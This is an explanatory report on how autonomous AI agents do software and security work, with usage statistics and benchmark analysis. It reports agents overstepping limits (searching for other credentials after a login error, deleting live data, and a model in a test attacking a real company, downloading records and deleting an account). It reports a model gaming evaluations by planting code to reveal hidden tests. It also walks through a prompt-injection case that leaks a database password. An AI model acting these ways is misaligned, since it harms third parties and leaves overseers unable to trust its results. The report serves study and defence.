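# Software engineering and cybersecurity abilities in autonomous AI agents: usefulness, misuse and accidents

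## Agents, code and attacks explained through one example

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a code editor. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. With tools, it can read the files of a software project, edit them, run the program and check the result, which is most of what a programmer does at a keyboard. People use agents for software work more than for anything else, according to the usage records in the next section.

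The same abilities matter for computer security. To fix a weakness in a program, someone has to understand how an intruder could exploit it, and to check the fix they have to try the attack. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, call agents' abilities dual-use because email, code execution and web browsing are as useful to an attacker as to an employee. An agent can also do damage without an attacker giving it orders, because it makes a mistake or reads text that someone planted for it. Once the parts of an agent are clear, an invented web shop with a faulty order page can illustrate all of this.

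### The loop

A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions, and so makes it an agent. (Some people call all or part of this a "scaffold".) *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the computer the agent is working on, then sends the prompt to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for a single action such as running a command or editing a file. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model replies with a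 message.

So the model never acts on the computer directly. It can only express the intent to use a tool, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) puts it, and the harness runs the tool. A person or a program can refuse the request before the harness acts on it.

The loop puts the user's request, the contents of files and the text of web pages into one growing prompt. Codex labels messages by role to indicate how much weight the model should give them. But these labels work only as far as the model has learned to follow them, and nothing in the loop itself stops the model from treating a sentence in a file as an order.

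### What an agent can reach

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, calls the set of things an agent can do its "action space" and argues that tools define it. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can access the files in a user's Google Drive only if it has a dedicated Drive tool, a browser plus the user's login, or a tool for running code plus an access token. The login and the token are credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove a right of access to a system.

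This makes the agent's owner responsible for much of the risk. The privileges an organisation gives an agent "directly determine the level of risk", according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies abroad. In practice an agent's privileges may be wider than its owner intended, because they include any credential the agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the permission system in its coding agent, describes an agent that hit a login error halfway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens to try.

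Permissions are the rules that determine which tool calls a harness runs immediately and which it holds back. A cautious harness asks the user before each risky action, but people who are asked many times in a row stop reading the questions. Claude Code's auto mode instead has a second model judge the action. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on most plans from August 2026. A harness can also use a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and that tools the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

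### The faulty order page

A company runs a web shop. When a customer views an order, the page's web address ends in the order number. If the customer changes the number, the page shows somebody else's order, with that person's name, home address and purchases.

The company is invented, but the flaw is common. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory from CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the US National Security Agency and Australia's cyber security centre, covers this type of flaw, which it calls an "insecure direct object reference". The shop checks who the visitor is (authentication) but not whether this visitor may see this order (authorisation). The fix is to make both checks on every request. The advisory also recommends replacing guessable numbers with long random ones, though it warns against relying on them for security.

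This one page illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a program or sequence of actions that uses a vulnerability. Here it is a single visit with a changed number, but in harder cases it is a long chain of steps. A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as nobody who could repair it knows about it. If the company had bought its shop software from a supplier, every other merchant with the same software would have the same vulnerability. If an attacker slipped harmful code into the supplier's next update, the merchants would install it themselves. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust.

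Flaws like this one are hard for conventional scanning tools to detect because the program does not crash and the page looks normal. Recognizing the flaw requires knowing that an order is private to its buyer. CISA says that each case is unique, that no standard component fixes them all, and that some scanners miss them or need special configuration. An agent that can read the code and work out what the page is for has an advantage in finding these flaws, whether an attacker or a defender is running it.

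### Four things that can happen

*The repair.* A developer at the company asks its coding agent to fix the order page. The agent finds the code behind the page and sees that it fetches orders by number without checking whose they are. To test this, it starts a copy of the shop in a sandbox, creates two made-up customers, logs in as the first and requests the second one's order. The order appears, which confirms the flaw. The agent adds the missing check and repeats the request, which now fails. It then confirms that customers can still see their own orders, adds an automated test to catch the flaw if it returns, and reports back. The agent exploited a vulnerability during this repair, but this was harmless because the orders were fictitious and the shop's owner had asked for the work.

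*The theft.* A criminal gives an agent the address of the shop and tells it to collect customer data. This agent cannot see the code, but it can open pages, notice the number and run the same test. It then goes through the other orders and saves a copy of each. The two agents do much the same thing until the flaw is confirmed. The company that supplies the criminal's model may run a cyber classifier, a filter that detects and blocks requests or outputs that could serve a cyberattack. But a request to test an order page looks the same whether it comes from an owner or a thief, which makes it hard to filter. And if the criminal uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters are published so that anyone can run it and remove its safeguards, there may be no filter.

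*The deletion.* The company's agent wants a clean start for its test of the repair, so it empties the orders table in what its notes call the test database. But a settings file points to the live database, and the credential in that file permits deletion, so the agent deletes the real orders. The company now needs a backup to recover them. Anthropic's list of causes of dangerous actions by coding agents includes the "honest mistake", with a similar example in which the agent takes a shared resource for one that exists only for testing. The list has a separate entry for overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. That entry would apply here if the agent had recognised the orders as real and deleted them because they made its test fail. The log could show the same command in both cases. Li and colleagues point out that either version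 is worse than a bad answer from a chatbot, because a filter can still stop a harmful sentence, while an agent's deletion has already happened.

The shop has a public form for bug reports, and the agent reads the reports to learn more about the order page. In one report, a stranger has written an instruction to send the database password to an outside address, and the agent does so. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The stranger had no access to the database but used the agent's access, a pattern that ASD's ACSC calls the "confused deputy". The attack worked because the agent read text from outside, had access to a secret, and could send messages out. Without any one of these, this particular attack fails, even if the stranger's text still misleads the model.

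### Who wanted the harm, and whose agent did it

Two questions sort these outcomes.

| What happened | Who wanted the harm? | Whose agent did it? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw is repaired | There was none | The company's | Usefulness |
| A criminal gets the orders | The agent's own user | The criminal's | Misuse |
| The real orders disappear | Nobody | The company's | Accident |
| A stranger gets the password | An outsider | The company's | Hijacking |

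The second question matters because a shop can reduce the permissions of its own agent but not those of a criminal's. Against a criminal's agent, the shop can repair its order page, and the supplier of the criminal's model can try to refuse service. The first question matters because an accident and a hijacking may leave the same traces, which show the company's own agent using a valid credential to do something ruinous, but only a hijacking involves an attacker who will come back.

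In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) also ask which actor, if any, has bad intent, but they divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They define misuse as the user instructing the system to cause harm. The stranger with the bug report is not the user, so hijacking has no obvious place in their scheme. Stein counts hijacking as misuse, while Li and colleagues keep the two separate and sort harms by their root cause rather than by what the agent visibly did. "Accident" combines two of Shah and colleagues' categories: mistakes, where the system does not know that harm will follow, and misalignment, where it knowingly goes against what its developer intended. Structural risks, which arise from many people and systems acting together, fall outside the two questions.

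Sorting these cases by what prompted the action helps the company decide whether to move a credential, stop feeding public bug reports to its agent, or call the police. The sorting is unnecessary for a filter, where the remedy is always to stop the action. Anthropic says this about its own filter, which judges tool calls by their likely effect, whatever prompted them.

Some cases are hard to classify. ASD's ACSC imagines an agent that installs security updates and has broad write access to a company's machines. A malicious insider without the authority to give such orders asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. By the two questions, this is closer to hijacking, because the insider wanted the harm and the agent belonged to the organisation that suffered it. It could also be called misuse by a user, since the insider made an ordinary request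 with no hidden text. Hijacking seems the more useful label because the fault lay in the agent accepting from anyone a request that only a few people had the right to make.

### An exercise that hits a real firm

A harder case comes from the testing of AI models. Testers measure hacking skill with capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target system, and with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a multi-step attack can run from start to finish. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of several such tests that had gone wrong. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. The agent was told that there was no internet access, but not which systems were in scope. In fact, a configuration error had left it with internet access. After failing against the intended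 target, the agent looked further, found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked it, downloading user records and deleting an account.

Judged by the two questions, this was an accident rather than misuse, as it was with the shop's deleted orders. The testers did order an attack, but on a company that did not exist, and nobody wanted to harm the real one. No outsider had planted instructions, and the agent belonged to the people running the test.

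That is the right box, I think most readers would agree, but it is an uneasy fit.

The shop's agent mistook real orders for test data. Claude Opus 4.7 described the site and its users as real in its written reasoning, but wrongly assumed it had permission to target the site. It treated the company as part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable, and it hardly ever questioned this. When Anthropic replayed the episode with added evidence that the company was genuine, the agent's behaviour did not change. It mostly held back when a notice on the site forbade access, and a firm prohibition from the operator stopped it entirely.

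In the terms of Shah and colleagues, whether this counts as a mistake or as misalignment depends on how one interprets "knowingly". In July 2026 Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, but by September it described them as misalignment and the conduct of Claude Opus 4.7 as reckless. If this was a mistake, the testers should have cut the connection to the internet, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. If it was misalignment, the model also needs different training, because an agent that assumes it has permission may do so again wherever the isolation fails.

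## What usage records show about agents and software work

In most of the large counts, software work makes up roughly half to nine-tenths of what AI agents do. The share depends on whether researchers count the actions agents request, the messages people send them or the tools people install for them. Each count has its own bias, and several come from companies that sell agents. Even so, software's lead over other kinds of work is large, given that Stein estimates fewer than 2% of the world's workers have computing or mathematical jobs.

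### Tools, calls and messages

The broadest count covers tools rather than agents. Developers publish many agent tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The tools come in small programs called MCP servers, which might let an agent read a calendar or control a browser. Stein collected 19,388 of these servers, mostly from the code-sharing site GitHub, and found 177,436 tools on them. Stein then used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to sort the tools by the kind of work they serve and by whether they let an agent look something up, reason about it or change something.

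Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of the collection, and servers for such work drew 90% of downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change things, for instance by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. This rise matters more for safety than the share of IT tools, because an agent that can only look things up may mislead its user but can't delete data.

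Downloads record installations of a server rather than uses of its tools, so Stein had to assume that each install meant one use of every tool on the server. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, and developers are over-represented. On Smithery, a registry that counts uses, IT tools make up 80% rather than 90%. The sorting by kind of work is also rough. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 78% of the time, but their agreement with each other was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on whether a tool changes things was much higher, at 0.7, so the trend towards action is better supported than the exact share for software.

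Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which customers build Claude into their own products. Claude classified each call. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50%, and no other field for more than a few per cent. These are shares of calls rather than jobs, so an agent that edits a file thirty times counts thirty times, while one that books a restaurant in a single step counts once. In a report on economic uses the following month, Anthropic (2026) noted that Claude Code splits coding work into many smaller calls.

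It is also hard to infer purpose from a single call. One of the riskiest groups in the sample consisted of calls with code for stealing access keys hidden inside ordinary-looking development work. Anthropic believes many of these calls were security tests but could not confirm this.

OpenAI's later figures are higher. *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, draws on more than 10 million messages from business customers. Coding and "system or agent operations" together made up nearly 75% of the messages sent to agents. But the second category is broad. It accounted for 32% of recruiters' messages, and presumably not all of those were software work.

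In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) use a different method to account for long coding jobs. They calculated the mix of requests for each user of OpenAI's Codex and averaged across users, so that heavy and light users counted equally. Software tasks still took the largest share among individual subscribers, business customers and OpenAI's own staff. The number of steps in coding work therefore cannot fully explain its lead, which may reflect Codex's origins as a coding tool. In a comparison that Stein compiled, computing work accounted for only about 30% of queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent.

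*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a study of 128,018 GitHub projects which found that between 22.2% and 28.7% of them already use coding agents. Researchers get such figures without providers' logs, by looking for traces that agents leave in a project, such as co-author labels, so the figures are probably too low. They also cannot be used to compare software with other work, since GitHub mostly holds software. Providers' logs miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine, as a careful criminal would.

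### Three reasons for the lead

The most basic reason is that agents act on computers through code, so a model that writes good commands is good at operating the machine. This alone doesn't explain why agents that click through web pages as a person does are no longer marginal. Stein attributes the rise of tools that change things mainly to browser and computer control, with running code playing only a small part. This is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because coding agents such as Codex have a built-in tool for running commands, and registry downloads don't capture its use.

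Developers can also check software automatically, by running the program or by running tests that other people wrote in advance. This helps in training, because a model can attempt a task many times and receive a reward whenever the tests pass, without a person grading each attempt. Users can likewise check an agent's work with less effort. OpenAI says that software "moved first" because it has tests and the clear context of a codebase, while other office work often lacks clear criteria for a good result. Anthropic makes a similar point about law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's answer may take considerable effort.

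This explanation would be weaker if people still had to read most of the code, or if agents did just as well in fields without tests. There is some evidence for the first. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and found that agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Tests can confirm that the order page now turns strangers away, but they can't rule out other flaws that nobody thought to test for. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

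The second finding is harder to judge. In *From assistance to execution*, OpenAI (2026) reports that from February the number of weekly Codex users at business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments and 5-fold in engineering. But legal departments started with almost no users, which makes a large multiple easy to reach. In data from June, Johnston and colleagues found that Codex produced 1.9% of the average legal user's AI output at these customers and 26.8% of the average engineer's, with ChatGPT producing the rest. If lawyers close that gap without anything like a test suite, automatic checking will matter less than most people in the field now think.

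Agents also write programs to do other kinds of work. An agent asked to reconcile two sets of accounts can write a short program that does it, and keep the program for next month. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of what the company's staff in business functions did with Codex. Most of their use was still something else, and the share may be lower at other companies, because OpenAI's staff are unusually comfortable with such tools.

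Scientists also use coding agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 research sessions, in which data analysis accounted for 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions. Agents also help build tools for other agents. Stein found traces of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, though people who publish agent tools are more likely than most to use coding agents.

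A fourth, competing explanation is that software engineers had a head start. They built the first agents, designed them for their own work, and were the first to use them at scale. Usage records cannot separate this head start from the properties of software, because both would produce the same concentration of use. Usage over the coming years should help distinguish them, since a head start fades as other professions adopt the tools, while an advantage in how easily work can be checked would persist.

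### Who directs a coding agent, and how closely

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read the transcripts and labelled each session's purpose, the user's likely occupation and expertise, and the outcome. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

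Training as a programmer made little difference to the results. The study counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had got what they wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software occupations and 29% for everyone else. Knowledge of the task mattered more. By this measure, an accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Across all sessions, the verified success rate was 15% for users rated as novices and 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher.

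The gap between novices and experts should be treated with some caution, because models rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, value and timing, but this does not remove the problem. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the code, and it left out automated runs with no person in the conversation, which made up a substantial share of activity.

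Over the same seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software, which includes deploying it and configuring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. An error in a running system can affect customers immediately, before a reviewer has a chance to catch it.

People also loosen their control as they gain experience. In its earlier study of autonomy, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving any steps in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newer users, where a turn is the work between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That seems plausible, but an interruption may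 come too late for an action that takes effect immediately. On the API, humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. All these figures date from before auto mode became Claude Code's usual default.

Most turns are still short. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. People are also giving agents larger jobs, according to OpenAI's records. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These figures cover what people asked for, which the agents may not have finished.

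### Why 0.8% can be a large number

In its sample of API calls, Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. It saw at least one safeguard in 80% of cases and some human involvement in 73%, although Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. These shares are reassuring, but the number of incidents also depends on how many actions agents take.

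A typical Claude Code session has about 40 actions, in four turns of about ten each. If each action is one tool call and 0.8% of them are irreversible, there is about one irreversible action for every three sessions. At a hypothetical company where 1,000 developers each run five such sessions a day, agents would take 200,000 actions a day, including 1,600 irreversible ones. Even if 999 out of every 1,000 of those irreversible actions were exactly what the developer wanted, there would be one or two unwanted ones every working day, or about 400 a year.

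The figure for coding could well be lower than 0.8%, which covers agents of all kinds, because programmers usually keep old versions of their files and can undo most edits. But Claude had to judge each call from its immediate context, and whether a deletion is reversible often depends on facts outside it, such as whether anyone kept a backup. A classifier that saw only the command and notes of the web shop's agent might have marked its deletion as harmless. Agents have also deleted live databases at real companies.

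## Benchmarks, trials and large projects in software engineering

Usage records show what people ask coding agents to do, but rarely whether the work was good. The best agents now often finish well-specified programming tasks that would take an expert a day or more. They do much worse when success depends on judgement or on whether a colleague accepts the result.

### How to measure a time horizon

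The time horizon is the most widely cited measure of what agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines it as the length of task an agent can complete with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the expert, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work unattended.

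METR measures the length of a task by paying specialists, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. In the original study, they earned extra for speed or success and had at most eight hours, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. Only successful attempts count, and the task's length is the geometric mean of their times, a kind of average that gives less weight to one very slow person. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long.

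METR then runs the agent six times on each task and scores the attempts automatically. It fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, so the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from eight to sixteen. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

The people who set these times were new to the code. Someone who has maintained a program for years may need far less than two hours for a "two-hour" task, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and researchers have since estimated separate horizons for cyberattacks.

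### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The first figure is close to METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, while the second is only an illustration. The curve has this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls with each doubling of length. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 1.5 hours (the 80% horizon) and even at 12 hours (the 50% horizon). These lengths are three doublings apart, so β is ln(4)/3, or about 0.46. Each doubling of the task's length therefore divides the odds by about 1.6.

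For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a task that takes an expert one hour is about 3.6 doublings shorter than the horizon, which gives a success rate of 84%, or about one failure in six. A 48-hour task, which is more than a typical working week, is two doublings longer than the horizon, which gives 28%.

The same curve would put the agent's 99% horizon at about 44 seconds, but this is a rough estimate because a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends. METR does not report 99% horizons, which would need many more tasks, most of them very short. But an owner who wants to leave an agent alone with a live database needs roughly 99% reliability, which the headline figure does not measure.

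Measured horizons show a similar spread. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The 50% figure averages over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who has learned which tasks it handles reliably can get better results than the average suggests.

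### Too few hard tasks

The horizons have grown greatly. The first four estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, and the last figure comes from METR's 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
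|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. Using its enlarged set of tasks, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

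The intervals have widened because METR is running out of tasks that the models can't do. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which left little to set an upper limit on the estimate. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably, according to Planned Obsolescence. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

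Small decisions by the analysts also matter more now. METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two versions of the task set, though the model had not changed. Both effects are small compared with the overall rise from a few minutes to about half a day, a factor of roughly 200, but they make it hard to say whether progress sped up in a particular half-year.

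A deeper objection is that each doubling of human time may not make a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption and found that tasks hardly got harder for the models between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest improvement, while the next tenfold rise, to five hours, took much more. This means some of the earlier growth in the chart took only modest improvement. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range the usual assumption holds fairly well, so the objection weakens comparisons of old models with new ones more than the ranking of recent ones.

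METR has since tested models on harder, messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. When the models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, they produced none that the researchers considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

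AI agents have continued to improve at tasks whose results a program can check. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on such tasks. METR based this judgment mainly on one task, a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

### When the agent cheats

When scoring is automatic, an agent can succeed by cheating instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. In some attempts, it used its intermediate submissions to plant code that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

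GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts. It is 11.3 hours if they count as failures, which is METR's standard practice, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

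For a customer, it is right to count cheating as failure, since a program that only looks finished is worthless. But an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the 11.3-hour estimate may understate its programming skill. The 270-hour estimate is based on the assumption that it could have solved every task it cheated on, and nothing in the data supports that. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so part of the result may be due to the test rather than the model.

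The cheating is also evidence about security. The agent had to find and exploit a weakness in the system around it to read the hidden tests, though nobody had asked it to attack anything.

### Passing the tests and pleasing the maintainer

Most software benchmarks rely on tests in the same way. SWE-bench, the best known, uses old bug reports from open-source projects. The agent gets a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes a change. The benchmark then runs tests that failed on the old code and must now pass, along with tests that already passed and must still pass. The web shop's agent did both kinds of check after it repaired the order page.

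According to a reader's comment on tdo's post, the best SWE-bench score rose from about 64% in spring 2025 to about 75% that August. Scores were already so high that the benchmark has little room to distinguish the much stronger models of late 2026. Comparisons now rely more on broader measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead that index.

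Human maintainers rejected about half of the SWE-bench changes that had passed the tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). At that rate, an agent that passes 80% of the tasks would have produced an acceptable change for about 40%.

The other half may still be useful. Maintainers also send back first drafts from people, and an agent at work can revise its change after a review, which a benchmark with a single submission does not allow. Some of the complaints, such as a wrongly named function, take a minute to fix. The finding is still a good reason to distrust test scores as forecasts of how much work an agent will save, because somebody has to read each change to find out which half it belongs to. METR found the same pattern in its follow-up work, where agents' results dropped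 substantially when the scoring covered all of the work and not only what a program could check.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its own index.

### Agents at work inside the laboratories

AI companies can compare benchmark results with what agents do for their own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is the most detailed account so far. Citing it, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Results varied widely by type of work. The agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

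Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures like these discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam compares time horizons, meaning the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, the horizons people infer from the chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models of early September, the inferred horizon is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

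A 33-fold difference in horizons corresponds to a smaller difference in success rates, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. With the slope from the worked example, a model whose horizons are 33 times shorter would succeed about 28% of the time on tasks where the other model succeeds 80% of the time. That gap is still serious for anyone deciding whether to hand over a job.

Part of the ratio may come from how the comparison was made. Forecasters inferred the long horizons from scores on Epoch's index because METR's tasks can't measure that far, and Naam acknowledges that the index may not be the ideal measure. Real research also includes tasks that nobody could finish, while a benchmark task has a measured human time only if somebody finished it. These objections could shrink the ratio a good deal, but they seem unlikely to remove it, because the maintainers and Epoch's staff,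 who looked at quite different work, were also less impressed than the benchmarks would suggest.

### Trials of developers' productivity

The share of tasks an agent completes does not determine whether it saves its user time. To measure that, researchers have to compare people working with and without AI. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer when they could, though they believed that AI had made them faster. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* discusses this result alongside the exponential growth in time horizons.

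The slowdown is compatible with the rising horizons. These developers had years of knowledge about their own code, which the contractors in METR's timing study lacked, so it was harder for AI to speed them up. The tools were also early ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a 50% horizon of only one hour. The 19% figure is now out of date as an estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed. The developers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up may stay relevant for longer, because much of what companies say about time saved still relies on employees' reports.

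Trials that require developers to work without AI on half their tasks get harder to run as the tools improve, because developers who rely on agents don't want to give them up. Those who gain most have the strongest reason to decline to take part or to leave out the tasks where an agent would help most. The results therefore underestimate how useful AI is.

One way around this is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active work. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

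Everyone in the pilot did the same task, so differences between tasks could not affect the result. But the pilot covers only that task, which suits agents well because a script's speed is easy to measure. The pilot also doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. If Opus 4.6 already saved its users time on this task, the total gain from Fable 5 over no AI is larger than 1.8. Running time doesn't measure the extra reviewing that Chen and Stratton found at firms with coding agents. The pilot does support the claim that better models can make a large difference to people who already work with AI.

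### Rewriting whole programs

The largest projects agents have worked on are not part of any benchmark. By early 2026, people had used agents to port a giant game and to write a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions). Each would take a person working alone weeks or months. The results had flaws, but according to Planned Obsolescence, they were better than most people had expected and better than the agents' measured time horizons implied.

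Later in the year, engineers did this with software that people depend on. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude ported Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig code, so Claude ported an average of nearly 49,000 lines a day. One person can't read that much code with care, so the engineer had to rely mostly on compilers and tests to check the result.

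GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), by Engineer's Codex. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

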